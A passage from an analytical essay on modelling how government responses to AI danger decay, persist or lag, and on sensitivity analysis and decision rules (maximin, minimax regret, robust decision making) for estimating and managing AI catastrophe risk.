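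A forecast that uses the average strength of a fading response gives too low an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In the small model, a response with a one-year half-life removes an average of 56 percent of the hazard between months 18 and 36, and the probability of catastrophe is 33.2 percent. A constant response of that average strength gives 29.4 percent. The fading response gives a higher probability because it is weakest when the danger is greatest. A second incident at month 30 would lower the 33.2 percent to 23.8 percent.

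### How quickly concern fades

Some of the best measurements of fading concern come from flood insurance. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy it, at federally set prices that don't rise after a flood. A jump in sales is therefore a fairly good sign that people have become more worried.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance in each community before and after large floods between 1990 and 2007, controlling for local geography and yearly trends in each state. The number of policies per person rose by 8 percent in the year of a flood and peaked the year after, at 9 percent above its pre-flood level. It then declined steadily, and the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Other researchers have found that the effect disappears within three to five years.

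The same rise and decline followed each new flood in a community, as the decay model assumes. Floods that cost little had as much effect as costly ones. Unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one reacted about a third as strongly, whether or not the two had similar flood histories. Homeowners who used the full fifty-year record would hardly react to one more flood, so Gallagher concludes that people either forget past floods or move away and are replaced by newcomers who never knew about them.

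The chance of another flood stays about the same, so homeowners who calm down are only returning to their earlier level of concern. If AI becomes more dangerous every year, the same calm would be a much worse mistake. Flood insurance also lapses unless the homeowner renews it. Gallagher suggests that contracts lasting several years could lock in the higher level of cover, and an ordinary law can lock in a government's response in a similar way.

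The economist Anthony Downs described a comparable pattern in public attention in 1972. In his *issue-attention cycle*, people discover a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realise how much it would cost to solve, and gradually lose interest. Downs relied on his own impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak in public concern. Activity then fell only part of the way back, and in areas such as defence, welfare and transport it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before.

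That figure probably overstates the lasting effect. The areas the study names don't include housing, which also peaked in the 1940s and, according to the study's table, was no busier afterwards. The study also counts a reorganisation as activity, even if the agency becomes no stricter. Still, it suggests that assuming institutional responses decay to zero is too pessimistic. If a response faded only to a third of its maximum, then with one incident a year and a one-year half-life, its average strength would be 73 percent of the maximum instead of 59 percent.

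### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known case for a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to Econlib's *Government Growth*, the American government grew very fast during the world wars and the Great Depression. Much of the wartime growth was temporary, but each episode left the government permanently larger. Some emergency powers stayed in statutes and court rulings, and New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War. Higgs's ratchet therefore resembles a response that partly fades after each crisis but settles at a higher level than before.

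Critics doubt that crises caused the growth of government. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914. Higgs recalls in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that other economists treated emergencies as temporary departures from a trend caused by population change or wider voting rights.

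The answer also depends on the measure. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in January 1950 to 3 million in June 2024, according to the Independent Institute. The US population more than doubled over that time, so by this measure the federal government shrank relative to the population, although state and local employment grew far more.

Sweden shows that a government can become large without a war, but it doesn't rule out that wars cause lasting growth in government. If the critics are right, AI regulation might keep tightening without any incidents, but if Higgs is right, that tightening requires incidents. Neither side measures whether rules against a particular danger last, though studies of repeal come closer to doing so.

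### How laws end

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark US laws enacted between 1951 and 2006 and recorded when Congress formally repealed any of their provisions. He found that the chance of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). Divided party control of the government lowers the chance of repeal by about 25 percent.

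Major repeals are rare. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) count 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), they report that repeals are most likely when a united party returns to power after a long time in the minority. They also find that Congress often repeals laws it made for a war soon after the war ends, which suggests that an emergency AI law might be less durable than an ordinary one.

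Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repealing a law is harder than passing one. Sponsors of a new law can adjust it and trade favours until they have a majority, but a repeal can only restore the old policy. The groups that benefit from the law and the party that passed it also fight to keep it. Over 60 years of bills in Congress, repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. This is a kind of hysteresis, since a law can remain in force after public concern falls below the level needed to pass it.

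AI safety laws may lack part of this protection. A programme like Social Security has millions of beneficiaries who would notice its loss. An AI safety law spreads its benefits over everyone and imposes its costs on a few companies, so the best-organised group might favour repeal.

Ragusa also finds little evidence that repeals are attempts to fix bad laws, and considers party politics a much better explanation. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that Congress would keep an AI law for as long as the danger lasted.

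Repeals peak ten years after a law passes, which is 28 capability doublings at a doubling time of 4.3 months. For a forecast of the next three years, formal repeal is probably a smaller concern than a law that stays on the books but loses its force. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, but cut its penalty for being uninsured to zero. The EU likewise postponed its high-risk AI rules without repealing the law.

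### Executive Order 14110

Executive action can end much faster. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, requiring developers of the largest AI models to report safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had lasted less than 15 months, or 3.4 doublings.

The revocation fits decay better than a ratchet, but the response ended abruptly instead of fading exponentially. An election set the date, regardless of what AI could do by then. By contrast, about three quarters of executive orders have never been revoked by a president. Revocation is more likely after a change of party, mainly for orders with continuing effects that are easy to undo, such as a duty to report test results.

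Some of the response survived. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up at the time of the order, continued under a new name. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal response thus fell to a low level, then partly recovered about 16 months later. A forecaster who assumed that federal action would only tighten, or that it would end completely, would have been wrong.

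### Overriding state laws for three years

The three-year override of state laws comes from a draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released that same month. The override covers laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Roll Call reports that federal rules, with fines of up to $1 million a day, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill would turn a minimum for state rules into a maximum.

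The draft fits none of the three assumptions well. The states would lose the power to regulate AI development and get it back three years later, whatever happened in between. Three years is 8.4 doublings at 4.3 months per doubling, and it is the entire period the small model covers. If the federal rules were stronger than the state laws they replaced, the overall response would still tighten at first, but the states couldn't tighten it further during those years.

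An expiry date also makes delay useful to a law's opponents, who only have to block its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it. For example, objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped to hold up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. With the override, delay would favour the states, because Congress would have to vote again to keep it in force.

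The override may never become law, or may pass in a different form. In July, House members introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were considering a stronger package that would override state laws but let the government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

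### When a pause should end

Hysteresis matters most for a pause, because someone has to decide when it ends. If development stops when the remaining risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, safety work halves the cumulative hazard every six months, and the pause itself adds no danger, then resuming after 6 months leaves a 50 percent risk. After 12, 18 and 24 months, the risk is 29, 16 and 8 percent. Each extra six months delays the benefits of AI by the same amount but removes less risk than the last, so making the conditions for resuming stricter eventually does more harm than good. That point depends on how much people value the benefits and how dangerous the existing models are during the pause.

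Strict conditions also guard against lucky test results. If the true risk is exactly at the trigger and a test is equally likely to err in either direction, half of all tests will show the risk below the trigger. Requiring a result at least one standard error below the trigger cuts that share to 16 percent, assuming normally distributed errors. But a developer that repeats the test every month for a year would still have an 87 percent chance of passing at least once if the errors are independent. With a margin of two standard errors, the chance is 24 percent.

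The drawback is that governments and companies may hesitate to start a pause that they expect never to end. It is hard to say how long they would hesitate. In the small model, a response that removes 90 percent of the hazard from month 18 and expires after a year gives a 36.6 percent probability of catastrophe. A permanent response of the same strength gives the same probability if it starts just before month 32. Fear of permanence would therefore have to delay a permanent response by nearly 14 months before the one-year measure became the better choice.

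Renewal could make a temporary measure the better choice. If insisting on permanence delays the response by six months, a one-year measure that starts on time is better only if its chance of renewal for the rest of the period exceeds 72 percent. The case for permanence also depends on the danger coming late. If the hazard is constant over time, the delay that would cancel out the benefit of permanence falls from nearly 14 months to six. Lawmakers could instead let a pause end when developers meet stated safety conditions, which would give companies a way to end the pause without setting an end date in advance. But lawmakers would have to write those conditions before anyone understood the systems well, and a later majority could still relax them.

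## Which inputs drive the spread in estimates

A forecaster has to guess the policy response's shape, trigger, strength, lag and duration. Nobody can investigate all five equally well, so it helps to know which ones cause most of the disagreement between estimates. The obvious test is to change one input and hold the others fixed, but the result depends on the starting values of all the inputs.

The small model, in which the risk without a response is 50 percent, shows the problem. Suppose the response is either a step or linear in time, its lag is 0 or 12 months, and its maximum strength is 0.5 or 0.9. That makes eight runs, with these probabilities of catastrophe in percent:

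| Maximum strength | Step, no lag | Step, 12-month lag | Linear, no lag | Linear, 12-month lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 12.9 | 31.4 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| 0.5 | 32.0 | 40.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 |

The worst run gives an estimate of 41.6 percent. When one input is improved at a time from there, a stronger response lowers the estimate by 7.7 points, removing the lag lowers it by 7.0, and switching to a step lowers it by 1.2. Making all three improvements together lowers the estimate to 12.9 percent, compared with the 25.6 percent expected from adding up the separate reductions.

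Starting from the best run and making each input worse separately gives the opposite error. The three changes add up to 43.4 points, which would put the worst case at 56.3 percent, higher than the estimate with no policy response.

Both sums are wrong because the inputs interact, as strength and trigger did earlier. Removing the lag lowers the estimate by an average of 16.7 points if the response is strong, but only 7.7 if it is weak.

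### Sobol indices

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Its most common measures are *Sobol indices*, which divide up the variance of the output (the average squared distance from its mean). The first-order index of an input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(E[Y \mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the output. To calculate it for strength, average the four runs at each strength. The averages are 24.3 and 37.1 percent, each about 6.4 points from the overall mean of 30.7. Their variance is 6.4 squared, or about 41, and the variance of all eight runs is about 87, so the index is 48 percent. This is the share of the variance that a forecaster could expect to eliminate by learning the true strength.

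The lag alone accounts for 43 percent of the variance in the estimates (its first-order index), and the shape alone for 3 percent. The interaction between strength and lag accounts for another 6 percent, and the remaining interactions for less than 1 percent.

The *total index* adds to an input's own share every interaction that involves it:

$$T_i = \frac{E\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

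$X_{\sim i}$ means all the inputs except $X_i$, so the total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew every other input. It is 54 percent for strength, 49 percent for the lag and 4 percent for the shape. These add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction counts towards every input involved. The forecaster can safely fix an input whose total index is near zero. A low first-order index isn't enough, because the input might still matter through its interactions.

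Larger models have too many input combinations to run every one. Testing two values for each of 33 inputs would take 8.6 billion runs. Analysts therefore sample combinations at random, and a standard method estimates both indices for 33 inputs with about 35,000 runs.

### The shares depend on the ranges

The 48 percent share for strength depends on letting strength vary between 0.5 and 0.9, so it doesn't show that strength matters more than lag in general. The next table narrows one range at a time and gives the new shares of the variance in percent.

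| Source of variance | Original ranges | Strength 0.8 or 0.9 | Lag 0 or 3 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength | 48 | 4 | 89 |
| Lag | 43 | 88 | 2 |
| Shape | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| All interactions | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A forecaster who is fairly sure that governments would act forcefully should study how long they would take to act, while one who expects emergency powers within weeks should study how strong the response would be. Both need to justify the ranges they choose for delay and strength, because those ranges are claims about politics.

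Shape accounts for a low share of the variance for a similar reason. The calculation switches between a step response and a linear response, which are fairly similar. If it switches instead between a step response and no response, the switch accounts for 68 percent of the variance. Disagreement about whether governments will act then matters far more than disagreement about how strongly or how late they would act.

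All eight runs also assume the same risk without a response. If that risk could be either 25 or 75 percent, uncertainty about it accounts for 77 percent of the variance, and uncertainty about the response accounts for the other 23 percent. If the risk could be either 40 or 60 percent, uncertainty about it accounts for only 37 percent.

Sobol shares also rest on the assumption that the inputs are independent, which political inputs often aren't. Suppose governments can act either quickly and weakly or slowly and forcefully. Only four of the eight runs are then possible, and they all fall between 31.4 and 34.6 percent. If instead competent governments act quickly and forcefully while others do neither, the possible estimates run from 12.9 to 41.6 percent. The ranges for strength and lag are the same in both cases, but the standard deviation of the estimates is 1.3 points in the first and 12.7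 in the second.

### How often analysts get this wrong

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis*, use geometry to show why changing one input at a time is a poor test. If the possible inputs form a cube with the forecaster's best guess at the centre, this method never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. With three inputs the ball fills about half the cube, but with ten it fills only 0.25 percent, so almost every combination of unusual values goes untested. Saltelli and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, found that 42 percent of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore their inputs properly.

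*Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models using global sensitivity analysis* (Butler et al., 2014) calculates Sobol indices for DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the economy, under three emission policies. The ranking of the inputs changed with the policy, over time, and with the measure of cost. Butler and colleagues also warn against letting experts decide in advance which inputs to vary. If AI risk is similar, a ranking of technical uncertainties that assumes one policy response may be wrong under another.

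### *Dissolving AI Risk*

*Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), by Bates, is the best-known attempt to include uncertain inputs in an estimate of AI catastrophe. Bates, who posts as Froolow, also built the time-dependent model. In a survey, 42 people estimated probabilities for premises like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe. Bates then drew one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 percent, and Bates's headline average was 1.6 percent.

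Bates argues that one very low answer pulls down the whole product, and high answers can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100 percent. That explains why so many results are low, but not why the average fell. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so random drawing can't lower a simple mean.

The fall came from the choice of average. Bates used the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability $p$ into odds of $p/(1-p)$, takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The 18.7 percent comes from averaging each premise this way, and the 1.6 percent comes from averaging the final results this way. The simple mean of the same 5,000 results is about 9.6 percent.

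The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event, and readers who defended it pointed to tests in which it had beaten the simple mean. But it doesn't work for combining possible worlds. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 40 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 20 percent, but the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5 percent, and someone who accepted bets at that probability would lose a lot of money.

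Another objection is that shuffling the answers breaks up each person's view. Suppose an optimist gives every premise 20 percent and a pessimist gives every premise 90 percent. Their overall estimates are 0.006 percent and 53 percent, which average 27 percent. Drawing each answer at random from the two gives a mean of only 2.8 percent, because most draws mix the two views. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the simple mean rose from 9.6 to 17.3 percent. Bates considered the difference tolerable given how uncertain the inputs were, but it is larger than many of the policy effects a forecaster might want to measure.

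The essay also uses the same model structure throughout. Bates searched for models of AI risk and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it with different numbers. Merging some premises hardly changed the 1.6 percent estimate, but catastrophe still required every remaining premise to hold. Critics replied that a model with several separate routes to catastrophe would give much higher figures. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed its own analysis, and the time-dependent model was a first attempt at one.

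The most useful result for policy concerns whether misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, which is the fifth premise. Bates found that settling this question would do more than almost any other to show whether the risk is high or low. Respondents who considered themselves experts put it at 75.9 percent, against 57.0 percent for the whole group, and their overall estimate was 29.6 percent, against 18.7 percent. Bates attributes almost all of the gap in overall estimates to the fifth premise, but the published averages suggest a smaller share. Replacing only that answer closes 57 percent of the gap starting from the whole group's figures, and 68 percent starting from the experts'. The fifth premise is still the largest single source of the disagreement, but it combines society's response with the AI's own abilities, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap is about politics.

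### Tests of AI forecasting models

Bates expected better numbers from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which maps the main disagreements about AI risk and how they depend on each other. Its 2022 report describes software that can accept probabilities for each part of the map. This software would be a good basis for a sensitivity analysis, but the report is mainly about the map.

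Most of the detailed numerical models forecast when AI will reach some level of capability, not the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and how soon superintelligence will follow. It samples its uncertain inputs at random and also reports some tests of single assumptions. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing an accelerating trend in time horizons with a steady exponential delays automated coding by five years, to 2034. If the time horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently, the date becomes 2030, so the choice of trend and the doubling time have to be judged together.

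Revising the model also had a large effect. With each version's inputs set to their medians, the new version predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the previous one did. The AI Futures Project attributes about three of those years to changes in how the model represents research, including a bug fix. Randomly sampling the old model's inputs could not have revealed this effect, because every sample had the same flaws.

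METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too much on one of its 33 inputs. This input sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight inputs. METR tests an input by fixing it at a series of values, sampling the others, and plotting the median date at which AI does 99 percent of AI research. This is close to a first-order Sobol index, but uses medians instead of means.

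In the model, the date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much capability has to grow to automate more of the work. Delaying the date past 2036 would take high values of both. A pause or a cap would change the growth of computing power and research staff, but that growth doesn't vary between runs. The model therefore can't show whether policy matters more or less than the two technical inputs. METR notes that its conclusion could fail if people deliberately slow AI progress.

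Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, lets users cap the size of training runs, tax hardware or subsidise research. The model doesn't make governments tighten these policies as AI grows more dangerous. Systematic tests of the inputs are left to other researchers and, according to the paper, can't fully make up for a simplified structure.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, tested part of that structure by switching on three optional obstacles to growth together. The simulated economy still grew by 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks. They also examined why optimal AI investment in the model is 24 percent of world output in 2025, far more than was actually invested. Assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed this figure. Also adding uncertainty about how far automation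 can go lowered it to about 15 percent. They don't report the effect of uncertainty alone, so some of the drop could come from an interaction between the two changes. They mention that the remaining gap may exist partly because investors expect regulation or heavy taxes. If so, expected policy is already affecting AI investment, and the model leaves this effect out.

Tom Davidson's model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, estimates how quickly AI will go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 random samples of the model's inputs and a ranking of their importance that Epoch AI calls "superficial". At a "wake-up" point in the model, investors notice what AI can do and start spending much more on it. There is no matching point at which governments notice and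 slow AI development, so society's only reaction to more capable AI in the model is to speed up its development.

None of these tests varies a policy response that reacts to danger. Gan's comparison of rules across ten versions of the safety technology comes closer, but the lab in it obeys every rule immediately. Such a response wouldn't be hard to add. In METR's model, for example, the growth of computing power could slow once automation passes a threshold. The model could sample that threshold, the size of the slowdown and the delay before it starts, along with the other inputs.

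## Averaging over response shapes or guarding against the worst

A forecaster needs probabilities to sample a response's threshold, size and delay, but there is too little evidence on how governments react to AI to estimate those probabilities well. Decision theorists call this *deep uncertainty*, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or how likely its inputs are. They have several methods for choosing a policy in this situation, and these can favour different policies even with the same numbers.

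Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines the standard ones. Write $L(c,s)$ for the loss if a government chooses policy $c$ and the world turns out to be in state $s$. (Manski works with welfare instead of loss, so the signs here are reversed.)

- *Model averaging* gives each state a weight $\pi_s$ and picks the policy with the lowest average loss, $\sum_s \pi_s L(c,s)$.
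- *Maximin* picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, $\max_s L(c,s)$. The name comes from maximising the minimum welfare.
- *Minimax regret* compares each policy with the best one for the same state. The difference, $L(c,s)-\min_d L(d,s)$, is the *regret*, and the method picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

### A trigger at month 12 or month 18

Suppose the step response in the small model can trigger at either month 12 or month 18, and the lag is unknown but could be 0, 12 or 18 months. The early trigger always lowers the risk, but it also delays useful AI and may restrict the wrong things. In this example, people consider those drawbacks as bad as an extra 15 points of risk.

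| Lag | Early trigger, risk | Early trigger, risk plus cost | Late trigger, risk | Regret, early | Regret, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.4 | 24.4 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 12 months | 19.6 | 34.6 | 31.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 18 months | 31.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Average | 20.1 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Worst | 31.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

With equal weights, averaging favours the late trigger, which averages 31.4 against 35.1 for the early one. Maximin favours the early trigger, because its worst case is 46.4 and the late trigger's is 50. Minimax regret favours the late trigger, which has a maximum regret of 3.6, compared with 11.5 for the early one.

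The three methods disagree because the benefit of acting six months earlier varies greatly with the lag. It is 3.5 points with no lag, 11.8 with a 12-month lag and 18.6 with an 18-month lag. Averaging favours the early trigger if its cost is below the mean benefit, 11.3. Maximin considers only the worst state, so it favours the early trigger at any cost below 18.6. With just two policies, minimax regret compares the cost with the midpoint between the smallest and largest benefits, which is 11.1. At a cost of 15, only maximin therefore favours the early trigger, while at a cost of 10 all three methods would.

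### Weights that nobody can defend

The equal weights are arbitrary. If the two shorter lags are equally likely, the early trigger does better on average once the probability of the 18-month lag exceeds about 67 percent. Someone who has watched the EU AI Act could defend a probability that high, but a person who remembers the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic might say 10 percent.

Modellers often justify averaging on the grounds that the average of several models has been more accurate than the individual models. Manski objects that this can be a result of algebra. Suppose one climate model predicts 2 degrees of warming, another predicts 4, and the truth is 4. The squared errors are 4 and 0, with a mean of 2, while the average prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1. Averaging therefore appears to improve accuracy, even though one of the models was exactly right.

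An average can also hide a very bad outcome. The late trigger's 31.4 percent is the mean of three worlds, one fairly safe and two much worse, and in one of the worse two the response achieves nothing. Averaging the lags before running the model would hide more, since a single run with the average lag of 10 months gives 26.7 percent.

The choice of method can matter a great deal in practice. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 climate-economy models from published parts, found the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The policy that maximises average welfare, with all models weighted equally, does so nearly thirty years later. In their models, emitting about 500 billion tonnes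 of carbon too much causes on average four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion too little, and the largest regret is fifteen times as high. A few terrible cases like these raise the midpoint of the benefits far above their mean. That doesn't happen in the trigger example because its three benefits are almost evenly spaced.

But the thirty-year difference probably overstates the effect of switching methods. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the lowest *mean* regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. With equal weights and the same units, ranking policies by mean regret is the same as ranking them by mean loss, because in each state the best policy's loss is subtracted from every candidate's loss. (In the trigger table, the two policies differ by 3.7 points on either measure.) So part of the thirty-year difference must have another source. It may be that the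 averaging policy was optimised separately, whereas the two regret policies had to come from the list of 100.

### Worst cases that somebody has to choose

Maximin needs no weights, but its result depends heavily on which states are on the list. In the trigger example, it favours the early trigger only if the longest lag on the list is between about 15 and 19 months. If the longest lag is 12 months, the benefit of acting early doesn't justify the 15-point penalty. If it is 24 months, both triggers are too late, so the risk is 50 percent either way and the early trigger only adds the penalty. A forecaster who is pessimistic enough to include a 24-month lag would therefore choose the later trigger, which is the less cautious policy.

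*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the same problem in energy planning. If one scenario is expensive whatever the planner does, small differences within that scenario determine the whole plan, so the cost of hydrogen infrastructure could determine how many power stations to build. An AI forecaster who includes a scenario in which catastrophe is nearly certain under every policy has the same problem.

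Maximin can also ignore the downsides of acting early. It would favour giving up 15 points for the early trigger even if the 18-month lag had a one-in-a-thousand chance and acting early then gained only about 8 points on average. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

Minimax regret avoids the hydrogen problem, since a state that is equally bad under every policy causes no regret. Its weakness is that adding a policy nobody would choose can reverse the choice between the others. For example, a trigger at month 0 that itself causes a loss of 25 points has total losses of 31.7, 34.4 and 37.9. Its largest regret is 18.8, so it isn't chosen. But adding it raises the late trigger's largest regret from 3.6 to 12.1, because it does much better than the other two triggers when the lag is 18 months. The early trigger's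 largest regret stays at 11.5, so minimax regret now favors the early trigger over the late one.

None of these methods covers possibilities that nobody has thought of, which is a serious limit for a technology as new as frontier AI. Manski describes the list of states as a list of "known unknowns".

### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* (RDM) starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Lempert, Popper and Bankes of the research organisation RAND presented the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

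1. The people involved agree on goals, possible plans and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how each plan does under different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
4. They compare the plans' strengths and weaknesses, or design a better plan and start again.

A water agency in Southern California used RDM to test its 25-year plan. The plan became too expensive in about 120 of 200 cases, and only when three things happened together: much less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and a large effect of climate change on imported water. RAND then tested a version with the same first steps, but in which the agency compared supply and demand every five years and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. With this rule, which is a policy response function with a trigger, the number of expensive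 cases fell to about 30. The agency chose a plan of this kind with some extra early improvements, which left 25 expensive cases.

RAND's other example concerns a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which Congress was deciding whether to renew in 2007. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues let that payment vary from 0 to 100 percent of losses, along with 16 other inputs. At almost any level above zero, the guarantee saved money. The official estimates had used a response function for future Congresses, set to no response, and that setting reversed their conclusion.

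For the two triggers, RDM would start with a standard, such as keeping the risk of catastrophe below 25 percent. If the response removes 90 percent of the hazard, the early trigger meets that standard for lags up to about 15 months, and the late trigger for lags up to 9. With a 12-month lag, the early trigger still meets it if the response removes at least 77 percent of the hazard, but the late trigger fails even with a full-strength response. Legislators might find it easier to judge whether a law would take more than nine months than to assign a probability to every possible lag.

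Someone still has to choose the 25 percent standard and the range of cases. The counts can also be mistaken for probabilities. Going from 120 bad cases to 30 means the chance of failure fell from 60 to 15 percent only if the 200 cases are equally likely.

RDM seems best suited to problems like a hidden danger level. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, simulated a town that pollutes a lake without knowing how much pollution would ruin it, perhaps for good. They compared maximising the average result, a precautionary rule and three versions of RDM, and the three versions led to similar strategies. Their conclusion is that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough *and* there are enough different policies to choose from. With only two triggers on offer, RDM has little to work with. (A LessWrong post, *tactical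 and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes software that would test AI governance policies on thousands of scenarios.)

### An adaptive speed limit

The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo prove a worst-case result for AI regulation in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or harmful. The firm and the regulator both learn which it is from scaling up, which is risky because it can't be undone, and from waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about the harm than society does or gains more from success.

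The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology itself, using only what it knows, and sets that pace as a limit. The firm may go slower but not faster, and the regulator updates the limit as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result, whatever the firm knows and however far the model allows its interests to differ from society's.

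The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. It is harder to show that the limit never does worse. If a firm that is more willing than society to take risks chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have learned something worrying, and society would want it to slow down too. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the limit is also the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon later.

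A companion paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows that without a hard limit, even a small difference between the firm's and society's attitudes to risk can lead to arbitrarily bad results for society. If harm would come as one large disaster, each month without one makes the firm a little more confident, and it continues even when society would consider that too little confidence to go on.

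The proof makes the strong assumptions that there is one firm and no foreign rival, that the regulator can enforce the limit perfectly, and that new information changes the limit at once. A lag of several capability doublings would violate the last of these. The proof also assumes that the technology can't be scaled back, although the Commerce Department did take two models offline.

For a forecaster, the most important limitation of *Technology Speed Limits* is that its "worst case" covers the firm's knowledge and motives, but not the danger. Regulator and firm start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and the regulator needs that number to calculate the limit, so the paper can't replace an estimate of AI risk. It also doesn't determine the shape of the response, since the best limit may tighten gradually or halt all growth suddenly, depending on how the evidence arrives.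 Unlike Gan's risk ceiling, which caps the danger per month, the speed limit caps how fast the technology grows.

### Preparing now and regulating later

In *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that rules for a new technology should be adaptive by default, with regular reviews and updates, because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. He identifies two problems that scheduled reviews alone wouldn't solve. Extreme outcomes may come before anyone can learn from them, so governments should work through such scenarios in advance. Companies may also get around a rule or fight it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as try to prevent it.

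Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would hold off on most restrictions and spend heavily on the ability to impose them. They want reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and legal definitions that an agency can update. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows why definitions may need updating. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock argue that hiring experts and setting up secure testing take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late. They also argue that even a 5 percent chance of improving the transition to such a powerful technology would justify almost any amount of public spending.

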